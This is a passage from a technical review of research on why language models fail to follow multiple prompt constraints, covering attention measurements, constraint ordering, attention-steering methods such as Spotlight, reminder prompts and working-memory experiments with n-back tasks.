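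Finally, an attention head can get a constraint from later tokens whose activations already encode it. For example, it could get the ban on commas from the last token of the prompt while giving no weight to the words "no commas". Someone who measured only attention to those words could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored them.

Dilution is still possible despite these objections, but the falling weights in the formula are not enough to establish it without measurements of real models.

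### Less attention when reasoning hurts

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that nearly every model they tested followed constraints less well when told to think step by step about them before answering. They tested 15 models, with and without this instruction, on two sets of prompts. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three simple constraints each. ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts that are more complicated, with some constraints that depend on others. The researchers measured attention to explain this surprising result.

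| Model | IFEval, direct answer | IFEval, reasoning first | ComplexBench, direct answer | ComplexBench, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 38.8% |

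Mixtral on IFEval was the only exception. Models with built-in reasoning showed a weaker form of the same tendency. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, about two points below DeepSeek-V3, and the two scored nearly the same on ComplexBench.

Li and colleagues read through the answers and found that reasoning helped with formatting and exact wording. In one case, a cover letter had to end with a phone number and nothing else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop after the number when it answered without reasoning, but not when it reasoned first. Reasoning hurt when the model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added helpful extras that broke one.

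Some of the harm may come from the grading. One example required an Italian haiku with no commas. The haiku that Claude wrote after reasoning had none, but it counted as a failure because the reasoning text contained commas. It is unclear how many other failures had the same cause.

To test whether reasoning draws attention away from the constraints, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the words in each prompt that stated them. They then measured how much attention those words received while the model wrote its answer:

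β = mean over *t*, *l* and *h* of (1/|*C*|) Σⱼ *a*ₜₗₕ(*j*), for *j* in *C*

Here *a*ₜₗₕ(*j*) is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to token *j* at step *t* of the answer, and *C* is the set of constraint tokens, so β is the average weight per constraint token. In the two models examined, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, β was usually lower when the model reasoned before answering. The drop was larger where reasoning had lowered compliance than where it had raised compliance, particularly in the early and middle layers of Qwen.

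A drop in β is partly automatic, because the trace adds text that takes up attention. If a head spreads its weight evenly, adding a 300-token trace to a 100-token prompt cuts each prompt token's weight to a quarter. This effect alone could explain the larger drop in the failures only if their traces were longer, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and compliance. That finding also counts against the simplest form of dilution by length, in which longer traces would do more harm.

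### More attention when the answer is wrong

Qi and colleagues reported that, on maths problems with constraints, seven models gave more attention to the constraints when their answers failed than when they succeeded, which looks like the opposite of too little attention. The gap widened towards the end of the answer.

Their measure starts by finding the smallest set of tokens that together receive at least half of a head's attention. Call this set *T*. The score is

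*c* = (|*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T*|) ÷ (|*C*| / *N*ₜ)

where *N*ₜ is the number of tokens in the whole text at step *t*. The first fraction is the constraints' share of the most-attended tokens, and the second is their share of all tokens. If constraints make up 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, the score is 3. The researchers average this over all heads in the last four layers.

| | Li and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
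|---|---|---|
| Meaning of failure | Breaks more constraints after reasoning | Gets the maths problem wrong |
| Comparison | Same prompt with and without reasoning | Failed and successful answers |
| Models | Two, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Seven |
| Layers | All | Last four |
| Adjusted for length of text | No | Yes |
| Finding | Larger drop in attention to constraints in failures | More attention to constraints in failures |

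The most important difference is in what counts as failure. A model can follow the constraints and still get the sum wrong. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs while writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". It correctly found that they had 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86. In the test with required keywords, models included more than 94% of the keywords on average, but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without constraints.

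The two measures can also move in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, 20 of which state constraints, and a head attends to all of them equally. After a trace of 300 tokens, the head gives each constraint token twice the weight of each non-constraint token. The weight on each constraint token has fallen by about half, from 0.010 to 0.0048, so β shows a drop. The score *c* rises from 1 to 2.1, because constraint tokens now get more weight relative to the other tokens.

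So the results don't conflict, since the studies didn't get opposite results from the same measure for the same kind of failure. Both could be right if too little attention to constraints leads a model to break them and too much takes attention from the problem itself, but neither study shows that this trade-off exists.

A larger gap in the evidence for dilution is that neither study measured how attention to each constraint changes as constraints are added. Li and colleagues varied whether the model reasoned, and Qi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers. So neither study tested the central claim of the dilution hypothesis, that each constraint gets a smaller share of attention as the number of constraints grows and that compliance falls as a result.

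### Why attention weights can't show the cause

Even a consistent correlation would leave several explanations open. A difficult prompt might both change a model's attention and make it fail, without one causing the other. The failure might also come first. A model that has started to go wrong may write text that resembles the constraints, and this text may then draw the model's attention to them. That would fit the widening gap that Qi and colleagues found late in the failed answers.

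Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gives a good example of how attention can mislead. The experiment used 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told Qwen2.5 7B not to use that word. In 90% of failures, the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". This looks like an explanation until one checks the successes, where the figure was 93%. (The first version of the paper had not made that check.)

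The amount of attention was also nearly the same in failures and successes. Among questions where the model strongly favoured the forbidden word, that word received 1.1% of attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. Yet the instruction cut the probability of the forbidden word from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes and only from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures.

The forbidden word's probability without the instruction did predict failure. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. These prompts had only one prohibition, so a model can drop a constraint even without many others competing for its attention.

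To look for causes, Rana used activation patching, copying activations from a run without the prohibition into a run with it to see whether the output changed. Rana patched the position where the model was about to answer. Patching layers 0 to 17 of the model's 28 had almost no effect. When the model had obeyed the prohibition, patching the last two layers raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.24 to 0.38. The prohibition had been lowering that probability through those late activations.

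Copying only the output of the attention heads in a single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention at that position accounted for the whole effect, though several layers together might have. The experiment covers only one model and one-word answers, so it can't rule out diluted attention in longer tasks with many constraints. A direct test would change the attention weights themselves, as attention steering does.

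### Does it matter which constraint comes first?

The dilution formula has no term for position, so if all constraints have the same score, they lose attention equally wherever they appear in the list. Dilution alone would therefore not explain an advantage for early constraints, though researchers often treat order effects as evidence about attention.

On the keyword benchmark IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means that models missed more of the later keywords. The ratio generally peaked at 150 to 200 keywords and then fell, mostly to between 1.0 and 1.5 at the longest lists. The researchers conclude that overloaded models stop favouring early keywords and fail more uniformly.

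Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a ratio of error rates has to approach 1 when a model misses nearly everything. Llama 4 Scout's ratio fell from 1.78 with 50 keywords to 1.05 with 500, when it missed 93% of them. If its error rate for the middle third of the list was halfway between the rates for the other two thirds, Scout included about 67% of early keywords and 42% of late ones with 50 keywords, and about 9% and 4% with 500. On that assumption, its bias toward early keywords grew slightly, from including them 1.6 times as often as late ones to about twice as often.

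The ratio is also unreliable when errors are rare. With 100 keywords, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only about eight in five reports. Its ratio of 0.17 suggests a strong bias toward late keywords, but one or two more misses could have changed that ratio considerably.

An advantage for keywords early in the list need not come from attention in IFScale. A model may work through the list as it writes and finish the report before it reaches the end of the list. It would then leave out more of the later keywords even if it could attend to all of them well. Checking whether the keywords appear in the report in the same order as in the list would help test this.

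Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, studied shorter lists with more varied constraints. They ranked types of constraint by how often models broke them, then arranged the same constraints in different orders. For each order they computed

CDDI = 2(*N*con − *N*dis) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of constraints, *N*con is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first, and *N*dis is the number with the easier one first. The index runs from −1 for easy to hard, to 1 for hard to easy.

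Six models received 24,000 prompts with seven constraints each, and most did better when the hard constraints came first. The share of constraints that Llama 3 8B met rose from 53% to 61%, and the share of its responses that met all seven rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. Qwen2.5 7B gained about five points per constraint. Order made a much larger difference, about 25 points, only when the user added constraints one at a time over several turns and the model rewrote its answer after each. In that setting, a later rewrite can break a constraint that an earlier one met.

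In a single prompt, Llama seems to have followed constraints better when they came early, so the order from hard to easy may not itself be what helped. When constraints on the language of the answer moved towards the front, compliance rose from 28% to 67%, and the same move raised compliance with punctuation rules from 23% to 53%. Two easy types moved towards the back, and compliance fell from 81% to 75% for rules about content, such as adding a postscript, and from 63% to 57% for rules about how the answer starts or ends. These losses were much smaller than the gains for some hard constraints. But compliance with length limits, the hardest type, rose by less than three points when they moved to the front.

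Zeng and colleagues explain the preference by attention, though they didn't measure attention weights. They estimated how much the probability of each word in the answer would change if a word of the prompt were missing. By this measure, constraints had the most influence in hard-to-easy order, and the model more often followed the types of constraint that had more influence. That is to be expected almost by definition, since a constraint with little influence on an answer will rarely shape it. In a random order, constraints at every position had similar influence.

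That last result agrees with Vasileva, who shuffled the constraints in every prompt of the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. With 2 to 12 constraints, the correlation between a constraint's position and whether it passed averaged only 0.029 in absolute value, and its sign varied. It was −0.073 with five constraints, favouring earlier ones, and +0.043 with eleven, favouring later ones. Even a correlation of 0.07 can mean a difference of several percentage points between the first constraint and the last, but a general preference for early constraints should not reverse as the list grows. When Qi and colleagues moved all the constraints in front of the maths problem, three of six models solved slightly more problems and three solved fewer.

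Both findings could be true, because the tests differ. In IFScale, the advantage of early constraints peaks at more than ten times the largest number of constraints that Vasileva tested. In *Order Matters*, when Llama 3 8B received all its constraints in a single prompt, reordering helped most with constraints on the language of the answer, which the Constraint Saturation Evaluation does not include. Position may therefore matter for very long lists and for particular kinds of constraint, but make little difference to a dozen assorted constraints in a single prompt.

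## Does drawing attention back to the constraints restore them?

The drop in attention that Li and colleagues measured is only correlational evidence. Attention steering allows a causal test because it changes attention without changing the prompt. If a model drops constraints because they get too little attention, giving them more should restore compliance.

### How Spotlight works

An earlier attention-steering method, PASTA (2023), reduced attention to everything outside the instructions, but only in certain heads, and choosing those heads took a long search for each model. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, did away with the search. In their method, Spotlight, the user marks the part of the prompt that contains the instructions. Then, at every token and in every head of every layer, the software does the following:

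1. It adds up the weights on the marked tokens to get their current share of attention, ψ.
2. It compares ψ with a target share τ, which is 10% in the main experiments. If ψ has already reached the target, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise it adds ln(τ/ψ) to the score of each marked token and applies softmax again.

Adding ln(τ/ψ) to a score multiplies the token's weight by τ/ψ before softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. The rescaling makes the new share fall slightly short of the target:

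ψ′ = τ / (1 + τ − ψ)

With a target of 10%, if a head gives the instructions 2% of its attention, Spotlight multiplies their weight by five, which raises their share to 9.3%. The new share is always between 9.1% and 10% for this target.

Spotlight boosts every marked token equally, so the constraints keep their weights relative to one another. If a single constraint gets 2% of a head's attention, Spotlight raises that to about 9%. If ten equal constraints share the 2%, Spotlight raises their total to about 9%, or 0.9% each. Spotlight therefore counters the attention that constraints lose as the text gets longer, but not the competition among them.

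### What Spotlight achieved

Venkateswaran and Contractor tried seven open models on IFEval, whose prompts have one to three instructions, and on prompts from Harada and colleagues' ManyIFEval with ten. These are the results for five of the models, without and with Spotlight:

| Model | 1–3 instructions: each one | 1–3 instructions: all | 10 instructions: each one | 10 instructions: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
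| Mistral 7B | 47% → 53% | 35% → 40% | 48% → 56% | 10% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53% → 62% | 42% → 53% | 53% → 62% | 15% → 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 62% | 42% → 51% | 59% → 69% | 16% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 64% | 45% → 54% | 63% → 72% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61% → 67% | 49% → 55% | 65% → 73% | 21% → 28% |

All seven models improved on both sets of prompts. With ten instructions, the joint pass rate rose by about six percentage points on average. Venkateswaran and Contractor describe this as an improvement of over 30%, a relative figure that is large because the rates started so low. Even with Spotlight, the best models broke at least one of the ten instructions in 72% of their answers.

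Steering raised the per-constraint rate by about nine points with ten instructions and about seven with one to three. A difference in that direction would be expected from dilution, but it's hard to attribute to the number of instructions, because having more of them doesn't seem to have hurt the models. Before steering, the seven models followed 55% of the instructions in the short lists and 58% in the long ones. Most likely the two sets contain different mixes of easy and hard instructions.

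The failures also clustered in particular answers. Qwen2.5 7B followed 63% of individual instructions in the prompts with ten, and followed all ten in 20% of its answers. If the failures had been unrelated, it would have followed all ten in only about 1%. Harada and colleagues, using the same benchmark, could predict the rate of following every instruction fairly accurately by multiplying the rates for individual instructions. So some answers in the Spotlight experiment probably missed many instructions at once. Steering may have fixed some of those answers and done less for the isolated misses that make up most failures elsewhere.

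The experimental set-up may also have lowered the models' starting scores, which would have given steering more room to improve them. Before steering, none of the seven models followed every instruction in more than 49% of the IFEval prompts. Llama 3.1 8B managed 42%, whereas Li and colleagues measured 75% for its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, separated instructions from tasks much as Venkateswaran and Contractor had, and their unsteered model followed every instruction in 73.5% of prompts. Adding Spotlight lowered this to 59.7% in one configuration and raised it to 76.3% in another.

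Spotlight's most persuasive result comes from conversations. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models five instructions at the start, then made five requests, keeping each answer in the conversation. The number of constraints stayed the same while the text grew. Compliance fell by 18.2% on average without steering and by 9.3% with it. This is consistent with longer text diluting attention to the constraints. The model could also be copying its own mistakes, since an early answer that breaks a rule remains in view as an example, and extra attention to the original rule might outweigh that example.

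### When steering harms the answer

Any attention the instructions gain comes from the rest of the text. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a competition between the instruction and its context. It predicts that a moderate boost will help the model follow the instruction, but that a large one will suppress details the model needs for the answer.

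In one test of Spotlight, Llama 3 8B was told to sound sad and asked how it would define art. With a Spotlight target of 20%, it answered the question in a sad tone. But when the target was raised to 40%, it wrote only about being sad and didn't answer the question.

Guardieiro and colleagues blame the way Spotlight sets the size of its boost. A head that gives the instructions 0.1% of its attention may be attending to something else, such as the user's question. With a target of 40%, Spotlight multiplies the instructions' weight in that head by 400, far more than in a head that was already attending to them. Their own method, InstABoost, multiplies the weight by the same factor in every head. Even with a factor of 19, the model's output was sad and still about art.

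The damage can be much larger when the task has a right answer. Kang and Kim set maths problems that also required a particular format:

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Spotlight, first configuration | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| Spotlight, second configuration | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no steering | 98.9% | 87.1% |

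In its first configuration, Spotlight made the model follow the format almost perfectly but cut the number of correct answers by more than half. Kang and Kim avoid this by checking the steering at each token. Their software runs the model with and without steering, and accepts the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model gave it at least a set fraction of the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise, the software tries again with fewer layers steered, until it is steering none.

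In the last row of the table, a few worked examples did as well as the best steering without intervening on the attention weights. This matters for the argument about causes because a format failure that steering fixes can evidently be fixed in other ways too. The examples aren't a general substitute for steering, since they barely helped on IFEval.

Steering also seems to do little for some kinds of constraint. On ComplexBench, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that it helped most with structural constraints such as templates and punctuation, little with constraints on wording, and not at all with requests to be helpful or supportive.

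In one example that the Spotlight paper presents as a success, the model still exceeds a length limit. The prompt asks for a speech of no more than 400 characters by an injured swimmer who has become a champion, with thanks to the coach and family. Llama 3.1 8B left out the thanks without Spotlight and included them with it, but both speeches run to about 600 characters. More attention to the words "400 characters" doesn't give a model a running count of what it has written. Steering did fix a count in another of the paper's examples, where the model was asked for two jokes and wrote four without Spotlight and two with it.

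### Hiding the parts that don't apply

Spotlight boosts attention to all the instructions throughout the answer. *Attend to the Active* (Lv, Qin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a method meant to pick out the instruction that matters at each moment, for prompts with several sub-tasks of which only one should govern the next token. For example, a customer-service prompt might tell a model to apologise if a parcel is late and to ask for a photograph if it arrives damaged. When the parcel is late, the instruction about photographs can only interfere with the reply.

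The method first identifies how the sub-tasks fit together, for example as alternatives or as steps in a sequence, and extracts the text of each. It then works in three steps:

1. It blocks attention between the sub-tasks, so that the model doesn't blend one with another as it reads the prompt.
2. For each new token, it identifies the active sub-task as the one that attracts the most attention from the text so far. It accepts the choice only if the attention is clearly concentrated and the move from the previous sub-task fits the structure of the prompt.
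3. It suppresses attention to the other sub-tasks while the model produces the token.

Lv and colleagues report that this improved compliance for every type of structure they tested, and that blocking attention in both places contributed to the improvement. The method still helped when the first stage misidentified some of the structure.

This method is closer than Spotlight to a test of competition among instructions, because it removes the competing instructions. It still can't distinguish dilution from a memory limit. Both explanations predict an improvement, since an instruction that the model can't attend to takes up neither attention nor memory. The second step also poses a problem for dilution, because it identifies the right sub-task by choosing the one with the most attention, which could only work if the right one usually had the most attention already.

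This method wouldn't work for most of the constraints in load experiments in any case. A ban on commas, a word limit and a required keyword, for example, all apply to the same sentences, so the software can't hide one while the model works on another.

### Repeating scattered instructions

Users can't usually edit attention weights, but they can repeat an instruction. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 71 conversations about images, each up to 20 turns long. At intervals the user adds a standing instruction, such as to start every sentence with the letter S, until there are six. A program then checks each answer against all the instructions so far.

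The models did badly compared with people, who followed 94% of the instructions when writing reference answers. When the researchers copied all the instructions to the end of the input, leaving the originals in place, compliance rose by about 22 points on average:

| Model | Instructions scattered | Repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

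The models also followed instructions more consistently. Epstein and colleagues generated four answers at each turn, and the share of turns where all four followed every instruction rose from 16% to 43% on average.

Because the task and the instructions stayed the same, this is a good test of whether the models could follow the instructions at all. Claude clearly could, since most of its graded turns came after all six instructions had appeared. If it had failed because it couldn't plan an answer under six constraints, repeating them should have made little difference.

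The test shows less clearly what had gone wrong. The copies may have helped because they were close to the answer, because they were together, or because they made it obvious that old instructions still applied. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble retrieving instructions scattered through the conversation. Dilution by length could explain that trouble, but so could other causes.

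### Does a reminder undo the effect of a second task?

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the most striking recovery, but much of it may have a more ordinary explanation. Mittal started from prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People are worse at this when a demanding task occupies them in the meantime. To test whether language models behave similarly, Mittal added a second task to the end of 90 IFEval prompts, each of which had a writing task and one constraint.

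The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. Without it, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B met the constraint in 86% to 89% of answers. Mittal reports that adding it reduced compliance by 2% to 21%. In percentage points, the drop ranged from about 1 for Llama with a trivia question to 19.5 for o4-mini with five arithmetic problems. Compliance fell most for constraints on how the answer should end.

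More arithmetic didn't always lower compliance further. DeepSeek's compliance was 78.5% with one problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five, though the last figure has a margin of error of about twelve points either way.

Mittal then used a different prompt. It opened with the constraint under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and closed with a sentence telling the model to remember its formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than it had been with no second task. The table gives the range across the three models, with the average length of the answers:

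| Second task | Compliance, original prompt | Compliance, reminder prompt | Tokens in answer, original | Tokens in answer, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | 82–88% | 92–93% | 558 | 248 |
| One arithmetic problem | 79–84% | 90–95% | 624 | 317 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 67–72% | 93–100% | 1,150 | 993 |
| News summary | 78–87% | 98–100% | 629 | 324 |

The answers got shorter because the reminder prompt leaves out the original writing task. In one of the original prompts, the model had to write an article about sports teams in capital letters and then say which instrument Jelly Roll Morton played. The reminder version asks only a trivia question, to be answered in capitals. This makes the constraint more prominent but also reduces the model's workload, so we can't tell from this comparison which change restored compliance. The missing task would also explain why models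 beat their own baseline, since the baseline prompts included it.

Some failures can't occur without the writing task. Mittal read 187 answers in which a model got the second task right but broke a constraint that it had met before. In 44 of them, the model produced the required ending and then carried on. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and had no words after it. The model finished the rap with "Peace!" and then summarised the news article, as the prompt had also asked. The model may have taken the rule to apply only to the rap, rather than forgotten it. The reminder prompt doesn't ask for a rap, so this failure can't occur there.

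### A fairer comparison

A smaller experiment in Mittal's appendix keeps the writing task in place. Each prompt asks for a short text on a neutral topic under one, two, three or five constraints, with zero, one or three arithmetic problems added. Half of the prompts end with the reminder. The entries below are joint pass rates without and with it, leaving out the prompts with one problem:

| Model | Arithmetic problems | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints | 5 constraints |
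|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 100% → 100% | 95% → 95% | 100% → 95% | 50% → 60% |
| o4-mini | Three | 94% → 100% | 95% → 75% | 50% → 74% | 25% → 40% |
| DeepSeek | None | 100% → 100% | 80% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 60% → 70% |
| DeepSeek | Three | 80% → 90% | 80% → 60% | 80% → 60% | 50% → 80% |
| Llama | None | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 100% → 90% |
| Llama | Three | 100% → 100% | 90% → 80% | 80% → 90% | 70% → 80% |

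The large recovery no longer appears when the results are averaged over all the combinations. The reminder added 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. Each cell covers only about ten prompts, so single cells are very unreliable. With five constraints, for example, the reminder raised DeepSeek's score by 30 points when there were three problems and lowered it by 30 when there was one.

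Mittal suggests that one general reminder can't keep several constraints prominent. That might be so, but the gains were also small with a single constraint, where the scores left little room for improvement. The two experiments also test different things. In the second, the prompts always listed the constraints separately, and only the closing sentence changed. That sentence doesn't repeat the constraints. A reminder that restated each one might do better, since Epstein and colleagues restated theirs and got much larger gains.

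Extra work appears to hurt compliance in this experiment, but the reminder does little to restore it. With five constraints, adding three arithmetic problems lowered o4-mini's joint pass rate from 55% to 32.5% and Llama's from 95% to 75%, averaged over prompts with and without the reminder. DeepSeek's stayed at 65%.

Prominent constraints may also make models less accurate at the task itself. In Mittal's results, adding a constraint lowered accuracy on single arithmetic problems by about seven points for o4-mini, three for DeepSeek and eleven for Llama. Mittal also reports that o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 27% when it had a constraint to follow, but the first figure is for one problem and the second is for three problems in a row.

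### Attention after training

Training can change a model's attention permanently. *LsrIF* (2026) describes a method for training models on logically structured instructions, where the reward for a conditional instruction depends only on the branch that applies. The trained models followed instructions better and attended more sharply to the constraints. Training changed the weights in their attention layers, and their attention changed in similar ways on general reasoning tasks.

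This fits the idea that attention matters, but training adjusts many parts of a model at once. A model that has become better at following constraints for some other reason might also attend to them more. To test whether attention caused the improvement, researchers could put the old attention weights back into the trained model and see whether the improvement disappears, or move only the new ones into the model from before this training.

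### Readable but unused

Spotlight adds no words to the prompt, so when it restores a constraint, the model must already have been able to read that constraint. Kang and Kim's method gives stronger evidence, because it lets steering change a token only if the new one was already plausible under the unsteered model. It still raised the share of IFEval answers that followed every instruction from 73.5% to 78.8%. In those cases the model could already have produced the compliant answer, but the constraint had too little influence on its output.

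Steering also works when there are no other constraints to dilute attention, so its success doesn't show that dilution was why a constraint had too little influence. In Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, Spotlight raised Llama 3 8B's success rate on a single instruction to express an emotion from 69% to 93%. Steering can also help when the marked text isn't a constraint. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used Spotlight to mark the two facts needed to answer a question, among ten paragraphs of mostly irrelevant text, Qwen2.5 7B's exact answers rose from 52% to 58%. Steering marks which part of the prompt matters, and this may help whatever the original problem was.

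In Rana's experiment, the model failed most often when it already strongly favoured the forbidden word. Extra attention to the prohibition might well prevent these failures, even though attention to it was not lacking when they occurred.

On IFEval, compliance stayed about the same across the targets that Venkateswaran and Contractor tried for Spotlight. If a shortage of attention were the main cause, one might also expect compliance to rise with the target. Perhaps the lowest target already made up the shortage, but they didn't report how much attention each constraint had been missing.

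To test dilution directly, researchers would first measure how much attention a constraint gets when it is alone in the prompt and how much it gets among nine others. They would then restore the original amount in the crowded prompt and see whether the model follows the constraint as reliably as it did when it was alone. It would be just as important to reduce the attention to a lone constraint to the level in the crowded prompt and see whether the model starts to break it. None of the steering experiments ran either test.

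## Do models have a working memory with a fixed capacity?

George Miller's and Nelson Cowan's estimates of the human limit, about seven items and about four, are less exact than they sound. Kutomanov recounts that in 1956 Miller regarded seven as something of a coincidence and was more interested in how people group items into larger units. Cowan reviewed the evidence more than forty years later and gave a range of three to five.

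A similar limit in language models would be a simple explanation for dropped constraints, since a model with room for eight rules would start dropping them when given a ninth. But memory can be limited in several ways, each of which would cause different failures.

### Slots, shared resources and interference

One idea is that memory has a fixed number of slots, and nothing is lost until they are full. With four slots, a person or model would keep four items and lose the rest, whether given eight items or sixteen.

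Another possibility is that items share a divisible resource. Capacity would then not be a fixed number of items, because each new item leaves less for the others and a demanding item takes more than an easy one. A model might manage forty simple rules but only ten complicated ones.

In interference, by contrast, items disrupt one another because they are alike, so ten phone numbers are harder to keep apart than a phone number, a face and a tune. Adding items matters mostly because it creates more chances for confusion.

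Attention, working memory and planning are all ideas from research on people. A model can look back at its whole prompt, so a constraint it drops is still available to it, unlike a digit that a person has forgotten. The model must have failed either to find the constraint or to use it once found. This is the main objection to calling the limit "working memory", and it makes the distinction between storage and retrieval important in every experiment below.

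### Matching letters from a few steps back

Psychologists often measure working memory with the n-back task. A person sees one letter at a time and says whether it matches the letter *n* steps earlier. In the sequence T, K, T, the last letter is a match if *n* is 2 but not if *n* is 1. The usual score, *d*′, measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart.

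Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5 in blocks of 24 letters. The model's score fell as *n* rose from 1 to 3, much as people's do. They defined capacity as the level at which *d*′ drops to about 1, which put GPT-3.5 at about three. They chose that threshold themselves, and a stricter one would have given a smaller capacity. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond *n* = 3 because of the cost.

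One result from Gong and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of slots. In a spatial version of their task, the model had to remember the position of an X on a grid, and it did better on larger grids even though the number of positions to remember was the same. They suggest that a larger grid may cause less interference between one position and the next.

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for a cause in attention. They trained very small models on the n-back task alone, 50 for each value of *n*. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, and its accuracy declined as *n* rose to 6. They measured how widely its attention spread with

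*H* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ log *A*ᵢⱼ

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. This quantity, the entropy, is zero if every position puts all its weight on one letter, and it grows as the weight spreads out. It rose with *n*, so Gong and Zhang proposed that dispersed attention caused the limit.

The evidence that the memory limit is a form of attention dilution is weak, because most of the models with a second layer or more heads scored above 95% at every level tested. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, also found that a two-layer model can learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly. A second layer helps because the first can copy the letter from *n* steps earlier to the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters.

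Large language models have dozens of layers, yet Xiong and colleagues found that a diverse set of them got worse as the memory load grew. So the limit must come from how large models, trained on ordinary text, do the task, rather than from their basic design.

### Finding the right item but misusing it

Dongyu Gong, the first author of both earlier n-back studies, has since tested the attention explanation directly and largely rejected it in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026). The study examined 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It tested whether a model errs because it fails to attend to the letter *n* steps back, or because it attends to that letter but the content of other letters corrupts the answer.

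The most informative trials contain a lure, an earlier letter that matches the current one but is not quite *n* steps back. At *n* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one or three steps back, compared with 4% of other non-matches. A model with too few slots would have lost the letter, but these models had evidently registered it and got its position wrong.

Gong then looked at where the most important heads were attending when models missed a true match. At *n* = 2, 3 and 4, these heads favoured a neighbouring letter in only 16%, 7% and 8% of such errors. The other errors occurred even though the heads attended to the right letter.

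The models' activations also contained the information needed to reject lures. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, could tell true matches from lures almost perfectly at *n* = 2. The models themselves favoured a random true match over a random lure only 63% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Gong also intervened on the models. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised *d*′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about the other items' letters, while leaving the correct item's intact, raised *d*′ by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*. At *n* = 3, this removal raised the *d*′ of Qwen2.5 14B from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its normal 2.42 at *n* = 2.

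This is strong evidence against lost storage, but it is less decisive about attention. When a model mistook a lure for a match, its attention heads favoured a neighbouring letter, usually the lure, on 91% to 96% of trials. Gong argues that this is normal for heads that search for a matching letter, and that the error is in accepting the letter they find. Erasing the other letters would help whether the cause was attention or interference, because a blurred lure no longer resembles a match, wherever attention falls. Sharpening attention had only a small effect, which favours interference.

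If the same is true of constraints, a model could locate "no commas" and still fail to act on it because other constraints have mixed with it. Gong's models were comparing letters rather than following instructions, so this remains an inference. It is consistent with the steering experiments, which restored compliance with constraints that models could read but weren't following.

### Keeping track of changing values

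A second line of research uses proactive interference, in which old information gets in the way of new, as when someone who has moved house gives out their old phone number. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long stream of updates to as many as 46 named quantities, or keys, and asked for the latest value of each. If a patient's blood pressure is listed as 120, then 128, then 125, the right answer is 125.

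With 46 keys, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per key, as that number rose from 3 to 400. When interference was low, most errors were earlier values of the same key. But more updates also made the input longer, so this result alone can't separate the effects of interference and dilution by length.

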